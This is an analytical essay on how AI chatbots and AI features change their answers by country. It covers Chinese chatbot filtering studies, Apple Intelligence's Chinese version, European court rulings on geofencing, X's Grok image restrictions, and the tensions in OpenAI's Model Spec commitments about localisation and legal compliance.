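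DeepSeek was also far more likely to block an answer after searching. Excluding questions it blocked at the input, it gave an unblocked answer 88% of the time when it skipped the search and 22% of the time when it completed one. The sources it found may have introduced forbidden material into the answers. But DeepSeek also controlled when it searched, and it may have done so mainly on the questions most likely to be blocked. The study does not separate these explanations, and Qwen showed the opposite pattern, answering 95% of the time with search and 80% without it.

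Output blocking was much less predictable. The researchers counted 349 questions that a service blocked at this stage at least once, but only 29 were blocked in all five runs. The filter reacts to the wording of the answer, which changes each time. "Who is the leader of China?" set off DeepSeek's filter reliably because almost any correct answer contains Xi Jinping's name. A tester who asks a question only once could easily miss an output filter, or mistake its randomness for a difference between countries.

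Users often can't tell from the screen which layer acted. A DeepSeek input block appeared without any warning and looked like an ordinary refusal from the model. Baidu-Chat sometimes sent the researchers a full answer but displayed only its first word or two, which looked like a fault.

The researchers recorded 57 short refusals that the model itself had written, such as "I can't answer this question." Questions that drew such a refusal did so in only about three runs out of five. In one run, Qwen answered that Qin Gang, China's former foreign minister, had not been dismissed but had moved in a normal rotation of officials. In the other four, it described his dismissal and the reports of an extramarital affair. Ablove and colleagues call these observations anecdotal, but the observations fit the paper's argument that training is too unreliable to satisfy strict legal controls, so companies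 add filters outside the model.

This does not make the five services jurisdiction-conditional, because tests in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan from 19 to 24 February 2025 found no sign that the restrictions depended on the user's location. The input blocks matched, and Baidu-Chat also stopped the same 14 questions before its search in all three places. The services connected to the same server networks as in the main tests, apart from one extra Doubao server in Taiwan.

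The researchers found no variation by place in how the services implement blocking or in which questions they stop at the input or before a search. They did not publish a comparison of output blocking by place. Switching Wi-Fi networks changes only the IP address, so the tests could have missed a rule like WeChat's. The results describe early 2025, when all five services were changing quickly.

### Apple Intelligence in China

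Apple's AI features for mainland China combine several of these layers with an explicit rule about who gets them. Apple released Apple Intelligence elsewhere in 2024. In March 2026 it briefly switched the features on for some Chinese users before it had approval. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, registered Apple's on-device AI service that July, according to a Reuters report summarised in MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China*.

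The iPhones also needed clearance from the industry ministry. ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) cites a *South China Morning Post* report that the ministry had given Apple permits to add two Alibaba models, Qwen and the image generator Tongyi Wanxiang. In November Apple also registered Apple Intelligence for iPads and Macs, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence gets registered for iPad, Mac use in China* (2026).

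At the end of October, Apple announced a developer test version of its Apple Intelligence features for China for 4 November and a public release in December. On 2 December, MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) still listed the public release as due later that month. Until the release, only people running test versions can use the features.

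The Chinese release leaves out Siri AI, Apple's rebuilt assistant, and Image Playground, its image-making app. iPhone and iPad users in the European Union did not get Siri AI with this year's software either. On its *macOS 27* page, Apple attributes the EU omission to the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. In China, unlike in the EU, Apple has also changed the models that answer.

#### The models and the filter

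Apple Intelligence can pass harder questions to ChatGPT outside China, but in China it passes them to Qwen, which also writes text from scratch and answers questions about what the camera shows. Baidu has a smaller role, providing image search. Apple's own models on the phone, which it has adapted for mainland users, handle tasks such as removing objects from photos and translating speech, according to *刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr).

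The adapted model seems to be the one that Reuters described on 14 August, citing three unnamed sources who said that Apple had trained a large language model for China with Alibaba's help. Apple and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters. On the basis of that report, The Next Web's *Apple trained its own AI model for China* describes Apple as the first foreign company with Beijing's approval to offer its own AI model on the mainland. Apple's announcement describes Apple Intelligence as running on models that Apple built, with Qwen added to some features, so the article's headline goes too far in claiming that Apple "handed the brain to Alibaba".

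爱范儿's *iPhone国行AI快来了，苹果如何打造“中国特供”模型* (2026) points out that Reuters did not say which weights Apple started from. If Apple started from Qwen, its model could have inherited behaviour that Alibaba trained into Qwen. If Apple started from its own international model, any new restrictions probably came from later training or from a filter outside the model.

There appears to be a filter. In August, Chinese reporters found text in a test version of iOS 27 about a security mechanism that Apple is required to include and that a local company provides. The phone would download and update it automatically. TechNode reports that, according to the text, the phone would process requests itself without sending them to Apple or the local company, although Apple would collect some information anonymously and share it in aggregate. 快科技's *iOS 27代码确认* (2026) describes the same arrangement, and neither report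 names the company. MacDailyNews calls the mechanism content filtering but gives no source for that.

If that description is right, this design differs from the filters that Ablove and colleagues studied, which ran on the companies' servers. A filter on the phone could work without an internet connection, and researchers might be able to reverse-engineer it, as Patrick Wardle did with the code that hid Taiwan's flag. Automatic updates would make it harder to study, because the list could change overnight without a new version of iOS. Nobody has published a test of what it blocks or established whether it checks the question, the answer or both.

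It is less clear what happens to requests that leave the phone. MacDailyNews reports that they go to Chinese servers and not to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for AI requests. But Apple's announcement did not explain where it processes data or which steps use Qwen, according to 极果's *国行Apple智能来了！能用哪些功能，哪些手机可升级，一文看懂* (2026), a Chinese buyer's guide. The on-device promise in the test version does not necessarily cover questions that the user sends to Qwen.

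#### Who gets the Chinese version

爱范儿 lists three conditions, any one of which selects the Chinese version, though it presents them as rules it has learned of and does not quote Apple:

- The owner bought the device in mainland China.
- The user is in mainland China, and their Apple account has a mainland billing address.
- The user is in mainland China, and nobody has signed in to an Apple account on the device.

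The first two closely match a rule Apple had already published. In October, before the announcement, Apple said on its support page that Apple Intelligence would not work on devices purchased in mainland China, or on devices purchased elsewhere if the user was in mainland China and had a mainland account region. Apple seems to have reused its test for switching the features off as the test for choosing between versions.

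Under these rules, an American tourist in Beijing with an American phone and account keeps the international version. A student who bought a phone in Shanghai and now lives in Berlin gets the Chinese version, whatever their account region. A Chinese citizen who bought a phone in Paris gets the international version there, but may get the Chinese version when visiting China if their account still has a mainland billing address.

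The sources do not settle whether that phone keeps the Chinese version when its owner flies back to Paris. 爱范儿 reports that users who have the Chinese version keep it abroad. MacDailyNews reports this only for devices sold on the mainland, and the second and third conditions apply only while the user is in China. Under both accounts, a phone bought in Shanghai keeps the Chinese version abroad. Apple does not explain on its support page how it detects that someone is in mainland China.

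Users get a clear message before their question goes to another company. In 爱范儿's *实测 iPhone 国行 AI* (2026), a hands-on review of the test version, the reviewers asked Siri to plan a four-day trip to Jiuzhaigou, a national park in Sichuan. Siri asked for permission to use Qwen and told them to sign in to a Qwen account. If the user refused, Siri did not answer the question.

That prompt shows the user which company will write the answer, but not whether a filter has removed something from it. The reviewers tried photo editing, translation and a stern message about a late proposal, but did not report asking any politically sensitive questions, so their reviews don't show what the phone displays when the filter removes something.

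## What local law requires, and the choices open to a developer

Apple built a separate version of its AI features for China to meet the conditions Chinese law set for offering them there. It is less clear when one country's law can control what a company shows people in other countries. European courts answered much of this question in disputes about online auctions, search results and an insult on Facebook. Those rulings are the closest guide to what a court can demand of an AI company.

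### How far a court order reaches

In 2000 LICRA, a French anti-racism league, and the French Union of Jewish Students sued Yahoo because people in France could browse Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. Yahoo replied that it aimed the site mainly at Americans, and that the First Amendment would prevent anyone from enforcing a French order in the United States. Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ruled in the County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) that he could hear the case, because displaying the objects in France was a crime there and harmed the groups that had sued. He added that Yahoo showed visitors from France advertisements in French, so it knew it was addressing people in France.

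Yahoo also argued that it could not block only French users. Gomez had appointed three experts to look into this. France's association of internet providers told them that 20.57% of connections used IP addresses that nobody could identify as French, and a survey had found that its members served 87% of people who went online from home. Multiplying the remaining 79.43% by 87% gives about 69%, close to the experts' estimate that Yahoo could correctly place some 70% of French users. Many of the rest used services like AOL, whose French customers had IP addresses that appeared to be in Virginia.

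Two of the experts thought asking those users to declare their nationality would raise the success rate to nearly 90%. The third, Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, objected that people could lie and that many would find the question intrusive. He also wondered why a French court order should require users all over the world to answer it.

Gomez gave Yahoo three months to comply, with a fine of 100,000 francs for each day after that. He told it to check delivery addresses too, since a buyer who hid their location would still have to say where to send the parcel. The court therefore knew that the geofence it was demanding wouldn't block everyone in France. It didn't order Yahoo to remove the items for Americans, though Gomez remarked that a complete ban would cost very little, as Yahoo already refused to sell drugs and live animals. In January 2001 Yahoo banned most Nazi items from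 its auctions everywhere, but denied that it did so because of the order.

A US district court later refused to enforce the French order because it conflicted with the First Amendment, according to a case summary by Internet Library. Media Coalition, an American free-speech group, says an appeals court reversed that decision in 2006. The appeals court did not settle the free-speech question, so Yahoo never found out whether the French fines could have been collected from its American bank accounts.

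The EU's highest court considered a similar problem in *Google v CNIL* in September 2019. People in the EU can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name, which is often called the right to be forgotten. In 2015 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, told Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine worldwide, but Google removed them only from its EU sites. It later offered to hide them from anyone searching from the requester's country of residence, whichever version of Google they used. The CNIL thought this was too little and fined Google €100,000.

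The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) sided mostly with Google. It accepted that a link seen outside the EU could harm someone inside it, and that EU legislators could have required worldwide removal for that reason. But they had not done so, and many other countries do not recognise a right to have links removed or strike a different balance between privacy and access to information. Google therefore had to apply removals to searches from all EU member states, and to prevent or at least "seriously discourage" people there from reaching the links. The court added that EU law does not prohibit worldwide removal, so a national court or regulator could still order it after weighing the person's privacy against other people's freedom of information.

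Nine days later the same court ruled on a comment that Austrian courts had found defamatory of Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician. Stones Law reports in *National courts can order worldwide takedown says CJEU in case against Facebook* that Facebook had already blocked the comment in Austria. According to the press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-18/18 Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), EU law does not stop a national court from ordering removal worldwide, as long as the court takes international law into account. The order can also cover posts that make the same allegation in slightly different words, but only if Facebook can find them without judging each one itself.

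These two rulings are compatible. *Google v CNIL* concerns what EU data protection law requires of every search engine, and that duty doesn't extend beyond the EU. *Glawischnig-Piesczek* concerns what a judge may order in a single case about a statement that a court has already found illegal. So a company can usually satisfy a general EU rule with a good geofence, but it can't assume that one will satisfy every judge.

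It is less clear how the Facebook ruling would apply to a chatbot. Facebook could search for copies of an existing comment, but a chatbot can make the same false allegation in new words each time. To catch every version, its developer might have to make the kind of judgment that the court said Facebook did not have to make. The court was also interpreting a law about companies that store other people's posts, which may not cover a company whose own model writes the text.

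### Laws about the public in one place

Most rules for AI services avoid these disputes by stating whom they cover. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A Chinese company could therefore run a chatbot only for users in Singapore without following the Measures, although other Chinese laws would still bind it. The five Chinese chatbots that Ablove and colleagues tested applied the same input filters in Singapore, although Article 2 does not require this.

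For services within the Measures' scope, Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. It also bans things that many democracies restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism. Under Article 17, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The provider does not have to tell the user that it has withheld anything.

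In February 2024 a Chinese standards committee set numerical requirements for these duties in a technical document. Providers should keep a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords and test the model on at least 500 questions it should refuse and another 500 it should answer. A model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. The permitted questions include some about China's political system and history, so a model that avoids politics altogether would fail. This gives companies a reason to train a model to produce an acceptable answer instead of a refusal, and it may be one source of the soft moderation that researchers find in Chinese models.

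Article 20 covers foreign services that reach people in mainland China. If one breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration can have other agencies take technical measures against it, usually blocking. China has since added other rules without changing the territorial limit in Article 2. Providers have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and a revised Cybersecurity Law with a provision on AI took effect in January 2026.

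Illinois places a similar territorial limit in its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025. The Act forbids anyone from offering therapy "to the public in this State", including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for tasks like scheduling and notes, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

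At least one company responded by leaving the state. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that people in Illinois who downloaded Ash, a mental-health chatbot, saw a message saying the Act had banned apps like Ash but left general-purpose chatbots free to cause harm. It urged them to email their legislators. Other companies left their apps unchanged while they waited for the law to become clearer. Whether the Act covers general-purpose chatbots depends on whether someone who talks to ChatGPT about depression is receiving therapy. The Act exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so a general chatbot may be exempt from a rule that applies to an app designed for therapy.

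Other American states require chatbots to add something to their answers. The law firm Baker McKenzie compares two laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. New York requires the operator to remind users periodically that they are not talking to a human, and to have a procedure for dealing with signs of suicidal thoughts. California also requires a suicide-prevention procedure, but the chatbot only has to disclose that it is not human if a reasonable person might be misled.

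California's law covers almost any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs. New York's covers only those that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a personal dialogue. The same product could therefore count as a companion in Los Angeles but not in Buffalo. Its operator could follow both laws for every user in the country, since a reminder that the chatbot is a machine does little harm to users who don't need it. A rule that removes information does much more harm when applied everywhere.

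### Grok's two limits

On one day in January 2026, X adopted both a worldwide rule and a geofence for the same kind of image. Its chatbot, Grok, made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, can create and edit pictures. In late December 2025, large numbers of users had begun asking it to alter photos of real people, mostly women and girls, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted many of the results publicly on X.

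*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites a Bloomberg report of an analysis that estimated Grok was producing up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, examined more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found that more than half showed people in minimal clothing and that 2% of the people appeared to be minors.

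Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another into xAI on 14 January. X published its new restrictions later that day.

Grok's account on X would no longer edit photos to put real people in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. For images that Grok generates from scratch, X geoblocked pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", which its statement didn't list. Some news reports treated the two limits as one. For example, Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, described the ban on edits as applying only where such images were illegal.

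The difference matters most where the law is lenient or unclear. The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate AI-generated images without consent, but *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that lawyers usually take "intimate" to mean nude. On that reading, a picture of a real woman in a bikini would be legal under the Act. An American user could no longer have the Grok account edit a photo of the woman, but could still describe her and ask for a new picture.

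#### Whether the limits held

The limits had obvious gaps from the start. X had said that only paying subscribers could now create or edit images, but on 15 January the Associated Press found that people without a subscription could still edit images with a button on X, and on Grok's own website and app. Its reporters also used a free account based in California to get pictures of people in bikinis (Kurtenbach). On 26 January CBS News reported that verified users of X, and people using Grok's own app and website, could still digitally undress people without their consent.

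Reuters also found that Grok still made sexualised images of people when users said outright that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI images still on the platform. This finding shows a failure to remove images, but not when Grok made them.

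These checks show that the restrictions on Grok were incomplete, but they show little about the geoblock. To test it, someone would have to send the same written request from a country where the image is illegal and from one where it is legal. X may have intended the California result, if it had decided that such pictures were lawful there. Without a list of the jurisdictions the geoblock covers, an outsider who gets an image can't tell whether it failed.

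The Law Society Gazette's *X’s Grok restrictions ‘a smokescreen’* (2026) reports that the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre had two objections to the geoblock even if it worked. People could easily get around it with a VPN, and users in countries without such a law could presumably still make images of people in countries that have one. Better location signals would fix much of the first problem but not the second, because X checks where the user is, whereas the law protects the woman in the picture. If she lives in Dublin and the user is in a country with no such law, the geoblock lets the request through, and her neighbours may see the result. The CJEU made the same point about search results when it accepted that a link seen abroad could harm someone in the EU.

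#### The regulators and the position now

The blocks in Asia were short. The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January and restored access on 21 January. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X and xAI promised further safeguards.

Ofcom was content with a territorial solution in principle. According to nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, its spokesperson said that platforms must protect people in the UK from content that is illegal there. The article also says that a platform can do this without hiding the content from users elsewhere. On 15 January, Ofcom called X's announcement "a welcome development" but continued its investigation.

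Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its global revenue or about $24 million, whichever is greater, and X could be blocked in Britain if it doesn't comply. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reports that when British ministers raised the possibility of a ban, Sarah B. Rogers of the US State Department warned that "nothing is off the table" in response.

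Britain's Online Safety Act was written largely for platforms where users share content with each other. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Act did not cover images made that way. The Act could therefore cover a picture that Grok posted on X but not the same picture made for one person in Grok's own app.

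In October Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law. According to The News International, Ofcom also disclosed new restrictions on Grok and said X had changed its systems to keep pornography from users who had not verified their age. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom's official case page, still listed the case as open after its update on 14 October. If Ofcom thinks X broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before making a final one.

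The European Commission has not decided its own case, which it announced in January. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports so far had assessed Grok as a risk. She argues that Grok is either part of X or a closely related system, so X was required to include it.

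An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which digitally undress people, took effect in the first week of December. Under its own rule, X may have to geoblock in more places, depending on whether the ban covers pictures of people in underwear as well as nudes. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones.

### Four ways to respond to a local law

A company that cannot or does not want to follow a country's rule everywhere has other options, and recent AI services have tried all of them.

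| Choice | AI example | People where the law applies | People elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply only there | Apple Intelligence in China | Get a changed service | Keep the usual one, unless the restriction follows them |
| Apply one strict rule everywhere | X's ban on Grok edits of real people | Lose the function | Lose it too |
| Withdraw | Ash in Illinois | Lose the whole service | Keep it |
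| Serve the same product and risk a block | Grok in Indonesia before 10 January 2026 | Keep everything until the government acts | Keep it |

Applying one strict rule in every country is the easiest option to build, because the company doesn't need to know where its users are. It also protects people whose pictures a user abroad might alter, which a geofence does not. But a worldwide rule based on Thailand's lèse-majesté law would be harmful, because people in London would also be refused a leaflet that breaks Thai law. One rule also cannot always satisfy every government. India and China both penalise maps that contradict their official borders, and their claims overlap, so an AI-generated map that follows one country's borders may be illegal in the other.

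A developer that withdraws from a country avoids building a censored product, but withdrawal does not achieve the purpose of every law. MrDeepFakes, a site for AI-generated pornography, began blocking visitors from the United Kingdom in April 2024 after the government proposed to outlaw making sexual deepfakes without consent. People elsewhere could still use the site to share fakes of British women.

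Sometimes a company keeps its product unchanged because it believes the law doesn't apply to it. When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the Chinese company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not bind it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The CJEU had already rejected a similar argument from Google, but Google had offices in Europe that sold advertising. A government has fewer ways to penalize a company with no staff or money in the country, and is more likely to block its service.

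A company can also make different choices for different parts of its product, as X did when it banned edits everywhere and geoblocked generation. But it should be able to explain the difference, because two pictures of the same woman in the same underwear may harm her equally, whether the user edited her photo or generated the picture by typing her name.

### The case for complying only where the law applies

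Google made a version of the main argument for local compliance when it entered China in 2006, and companies could make the same case for a chatbot today. It has four premises:

1. People are better off with a restricted service than with none.
2. The restriction affects only people in the territory whose law requires it.
3. Those people know about it.
4. The law is legitimate.

If all four are true, complying locally seems clearly better than leaving the country or applying its rule to users everywhere. But often at least one of them is false.

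#### Partial access and no access

Whether a restricted service is better than none depends on what the company removes. Users may lose only one identifiable thing and keep many others. Someone in Bangkok who can't get the leaflet can still use the chatbot to check a contract or learn about a medicine. Grok users who can't make pictures of strangers in underwear can still use the rest of Grok.

The premise is much weaker when the service gives a false answer. Qwen 3's claim that China had always pursued religious freedom for Uyghurs would leave a trusting reader worse informed than an error message would. The reader might still benefit overall if they mostly ask about recipes and homework, but that benefit doesn't justify the false answer, because the company could have refused that question and still answered the others.

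Refusing a government's request may not lead to a block, and a company that complies at the first request never finds out whether it would have. Governments may be reluctant to cut off a popular service, and some companies have help from their own government, as the American warning to Britain shows. But refusing puts people who depend on the service at risk of losing it. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok and restored it only after the companies had made promises.

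#### Whether the restriction stays inside the border

The courts have been fairly tolerant of geofences that miss some people inside the territory. The French court accepted a filter that might miss one in ten French users, and the CJEU asked Google only to "seriously discourage" people from reaching the links.

For freedom of expression, restricting people outside the territory is the more serious failure, because the company has no legal reason to restrict them. A phone bought in Shanghai keeps Apple's Chinese version in Berlin, and measurements of chatbots have found other kinds of spillover. A company that relies on its restrictions staying within the territory should therefore test its service from both inside and outside.

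Even a geoblock that works may not help the company's case when the law protects people from having images made of them. If the geoblock on Grok worked perfectly, users elsewhere could still make sexualised images of a woman in Ireland. The argument for a worldwide rule is stronger here than the argument for local compliance, because people in other countries have little legitimate interest in making such images without her consent, though they do have a legitimate interest in criticising a foreign king.

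#### What people know

Much of a restricted service's value depends on users knowing when to look elsewhere, and for that they need to know that a particular answer is restricted, not just that the service is. People in Illinois knew this about Ash because the app did not open and its message cited a law. X announced that a geoblock existed but didn't say where, so a user whose request failed couldn't be sure that a law was the reason.

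China's Interim Measures let providers decide whether to disclose restrictions to users, and companies may worry that a clear notice would annoy the authorities. Google showed such notices in China, so this worry doesn't always prevent disclosure. A company can't claim that its users know about a restriction just because newspapers have reported it.

#### Whether the law is legitimate

The usual international test of whether a restriction on expression is legitimate comes from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined. The restriction has to be set out clearly in law and be necessary for an accepted aim, such as protecting other people's rights, national security, public order or public health. It also has to restrict no more than that aim requires. A law's legitimacy does not depend on whether an elected parliament or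 a dictatorship passed it. For example, a Chinese ban on child sexual abuse images serves the same purpose as a British one.

Laws against making sexual images of real people without consent do well on this test. They protect those people's privacy and reputation and leave nearly all other expression alone. But such a law can still be too broad. A rule against every AI picture of a real person in swimwear, for example, would also ban a cartoon of a politician on a beach.

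Illinois's ban on AI therapy has a good aim, because bad advice can seriously harm someone in a mental-health crisis, but it is harder to say whether the ban is necessary. New York tries to reduce a related danger by requiring reminders and a suicide-prevention procedure while leaving companion chatbots available. Supporters of the Illinois ban could answer that a reminder doesn't make bad treatment safe. Evidence about how well AI therapy apps work would help settle the question, and the answer could change as the apps improve.

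Lèse-majesté laws do badly on the Covenant's test for restricting speech. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, expressed concern about them in 2011 and said that heads of state are legitimately open to criticism. Thailand has joined the Covenant, but China has signed it without ratifying it, so the treaty does not fully bind the Chinese government. By the same test, though, Article 4's ban on damaging the country's image is too vague for a developer or user to know what it covers, and embarrassment to a government is not an accepted reason to restrict speech. The parts of Article 4 on terrorism and ethnic hatred come closer to meeting the test, depending on how officials use them.

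The full argument supports geofencing to comply with a clear and narrow law, provided the developer notifies the user. It does not support giving false answers or restricting users abroad, whatever the law requires. It also does not settle what a developer should do when a legitimate service faces an illegitimate rule.

### When the law conflicts with human rights

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights address that last case. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011, and they are not legally binding. Principle 23 asks companies to obey local law wherever they operate and to respect internationally recognised human rights. When a law prevents a company from doing both, it should "seek ways to honour the principles" of those rights. The official commentary adds that the company should go as far as circumstances allow and be able to show what it tried.

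This means a company can't treat legal compliance as a complete defence, but it doesn't determine when the company should leave a country. The Principles also advise companies to consider what harm they might cause by ending a harmful business relationship. Leaving a country calls for a similar judgment. Withdrawing a chatbot could deprive millions of people of a useful source of medical information, while keeping it available could make a censored product seem respectable.

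The Global Network Initiative gives its member companies practical instructions for handling government demands. Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, human-rights groups and others founded it in 2008, after criticism of how American internet companies had behaved in China. Companies should ask governments to put demands in writing and identify the legal basis. They should interpret demands and the government's jurisdiction narrowly, ask for changes to demands that are too broad, and consider challenging them in court. They should also tell users clearly when they have blocked something, unless the law prevents it.

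Suppose Thai officials tell a chatbot company to stop producing insults to the king. A company following the Initiative's approach would first ask for a written order that cites the law. It would then restrict only what the order covers, and only for people in Thailand. A law student could still ask how lèse-majesté works, and a Thai emigrant in London could still get a leaflet insulting the king. Someone in Bangkok who asked for the same leaflet would see a message naming the law.

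The same steps would be harder to follow in China. The Interim Measures impose a general duty in advance, so there may be no individual order to narrow or challenge. A model also does better on the technical tests if it answers some political questions instead of refusing them. A company could still choose the shortest list of restrictions it thinks the authorities will accept, have its model refuse honestly where the tests allow it, and show a notice when its filter acts. If officials make approval conditional on the service telling users falsehoods and concealing the restriction, partial access is no longer a good reason to stay.

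## What companies disclose about country-specific behaviour

A company that changes its answers to comply with a local law must also decide how much to tell people. Some companies tell users nothing, and others have published the government's demand. The options in between are easy to confuse, because a general statement such as "we comply with local law" and a specific one such as "we left a paragraph out of this answer because of Thai law" can both seem transparent.

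### Degrees of disclosure

If a user in Bangkok asks for a leaflet criticising the king and gets one with no criticism, how much she learns about the reason depends on how much the company discloses.

| Degree | What the company provides | What the user in Bangkok learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No statement | Nothing, and the leaflet looks like the model's best effort |
| General clause | A line in its terms or help pages that law may affect answers | Some answers may be restricted, but not which ones |
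| List by country | A page describing what the service changes in each country | The service restricts criticism of the king in Thailand, if she finds the page |
| In-answer notice | A statement inside the response that the service left something out, or added something, because of a named law | This leaflet is incomplete, and why |
| Published demand | The government's order or request | Who asked for the restriction, on what legal basis, and whether the company went further than it had to |

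A general clause protects the company more than it informs the user. Because it applies equally to every answer, the user learns nothing from it about the particular answer she is reading. Repeating the clause, as Yahoo China did in 2006 by putting the same line on every results page, doesn't make it more informative.

A list of restrictions by country is most useful to journalists and researchers, who can test the service against it. If they find a restriction that isn't on the list, they can ask the company to explain it. Few users would read such a list before asking a question.

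A notice in the answer immediately tells the user that something is missing, so she can look for it elsewhere. But she must still trust the company's claim that a law required the omission. Publishing the legal demand lets other people check that claim. Google did both in France and Germany, where its notices linked to the legal requests in the archive now called Lumen.

A company can disclose one kind of information well and another badly. It could publish every demand it receives without telling users when an answer is restricted, or label every restricted answer but keep the demands secret.

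### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI's written commitments about localisation are spread across several documents and are not entirely consistent. The main document is the *Model Spec*, in which OpenAI (2025) describes how it wants its models to behave. The Spec ranks its rules by authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. They are followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, developer-level rules, user-level rules and finally guidelines, which the model can set aside when the context suggests it should. For example, it can swear when a user asks it to talk like a realistic pirate.

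In the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI commits to never letting localisation override a principle above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as user-level defaults, one step above guidelines. The commitment therefore covers both, but the exception lets OpenAI override them to comply with local law.

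The Spec also contains two safeguards. OpenAI promises "further transparency" when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour because of local laws, especially where this could affect people's fundamental rights, but it doesn't specify what form that would take. It also lists principles that apply to every use of its models, with no exception for legal compliance. These rule out using the models for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation, or to erode participation in civic processes. Under these rules, a local law could justify leaving something out of an answer but not helping the police to persecute dissidents.

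In its February 2026 statement on localisation, OpenAI went further, promising that each response would indicate what type of information had been omitted for legal reasons and why, without revealing the content itself. Responses would also identify any information that OpenAI added. OpenAI did not say that these notices would name the law or the country, nor did it promise to publish the demands it receives from governments.

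The statement also repeats the rule that localisation may not override the Spec's binding rules, but omits the exception for legal compliance. OpenAI adds that localisation cannot change the substance or balance of the facts. A law could require such a change, and OpenAI would then have to either break that promise or decline to use the exception.

#### A law that requires a statement of fact

Some laws that require a statement cause no conflict. New York, for example, requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human. The statement is true, and OpenAI could mark it as an addition without changing the rest of the answer.

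Suppose a country claims an island that its neighbour has governed for decades. The country's parliament passes a law that requires any chatbot discussing the island to say that it belongs to the country, and forbids any chatbot to say otherwise.

OpenAI could accept the first part of the law alone, because ChatGPT could explain that the law requires it to describe the island as national territory, and then say who governs it and what the neighbour claims. The second part would require ChatGPT to leave out who governs the island, which would change the balance of the facts even if a notice disclosed the omission. The exception in the October Spec allows this change, but the February promise, taken literally, does not.

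Obeying local law seems to count as localisation in both texts, so it is hard to reconcile them by arguing that the February promise doesn't apply to legal compliance. The Spec's exception would be unnecessary if legal compliance were not part of localisation. The February statement lists respect for local laws, alongside local languages and accents, as part of what makes AI locally relevant.

A better argument is that a clear notice prevents an omission from making the answer unbalanced, because the user knows that information is missing. This works fairly well when a law only requires silence, but badly when the answer also contains a false statement. For example, a service can label a false claim about who governs an island as required by law, but if it has to leave out the correction, the user still doesn't know who governs the island.

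ChatGPT could also refuse to discuss the island at all and explain why. This would avoid distorting the facts and would comply with a law that applies only to chatbots that discuss the island. But users would get no other information about the island either, such as ferry times.

The two texts therefore conflict when a law requires a falsehood, bans the correction and doesn't let the company stay silent. In that case, OpenAI would have to break the law, break its February promise or leave the country. Democracies can create similar problems, as India's map law does whenever a map has to show a disputed border.

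#### Later changes and the limits of the promises

In its March 2026 article about the Spec, OpenAI said it would never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It did not repeat the legal exception there either. But a filter or further training could also change an answer, and OpenAI points out that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product around it.

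OpenAI also calls the Spec a target that its models may not yet meet. It usually aims to write rules up to three months ahead of the models' current behaviour. This gap could explain why a model sometimes words a notice badly or omits one. It is a weaker excuse when a separate filter removes the text, because the company can set the filter to show a fixed message.

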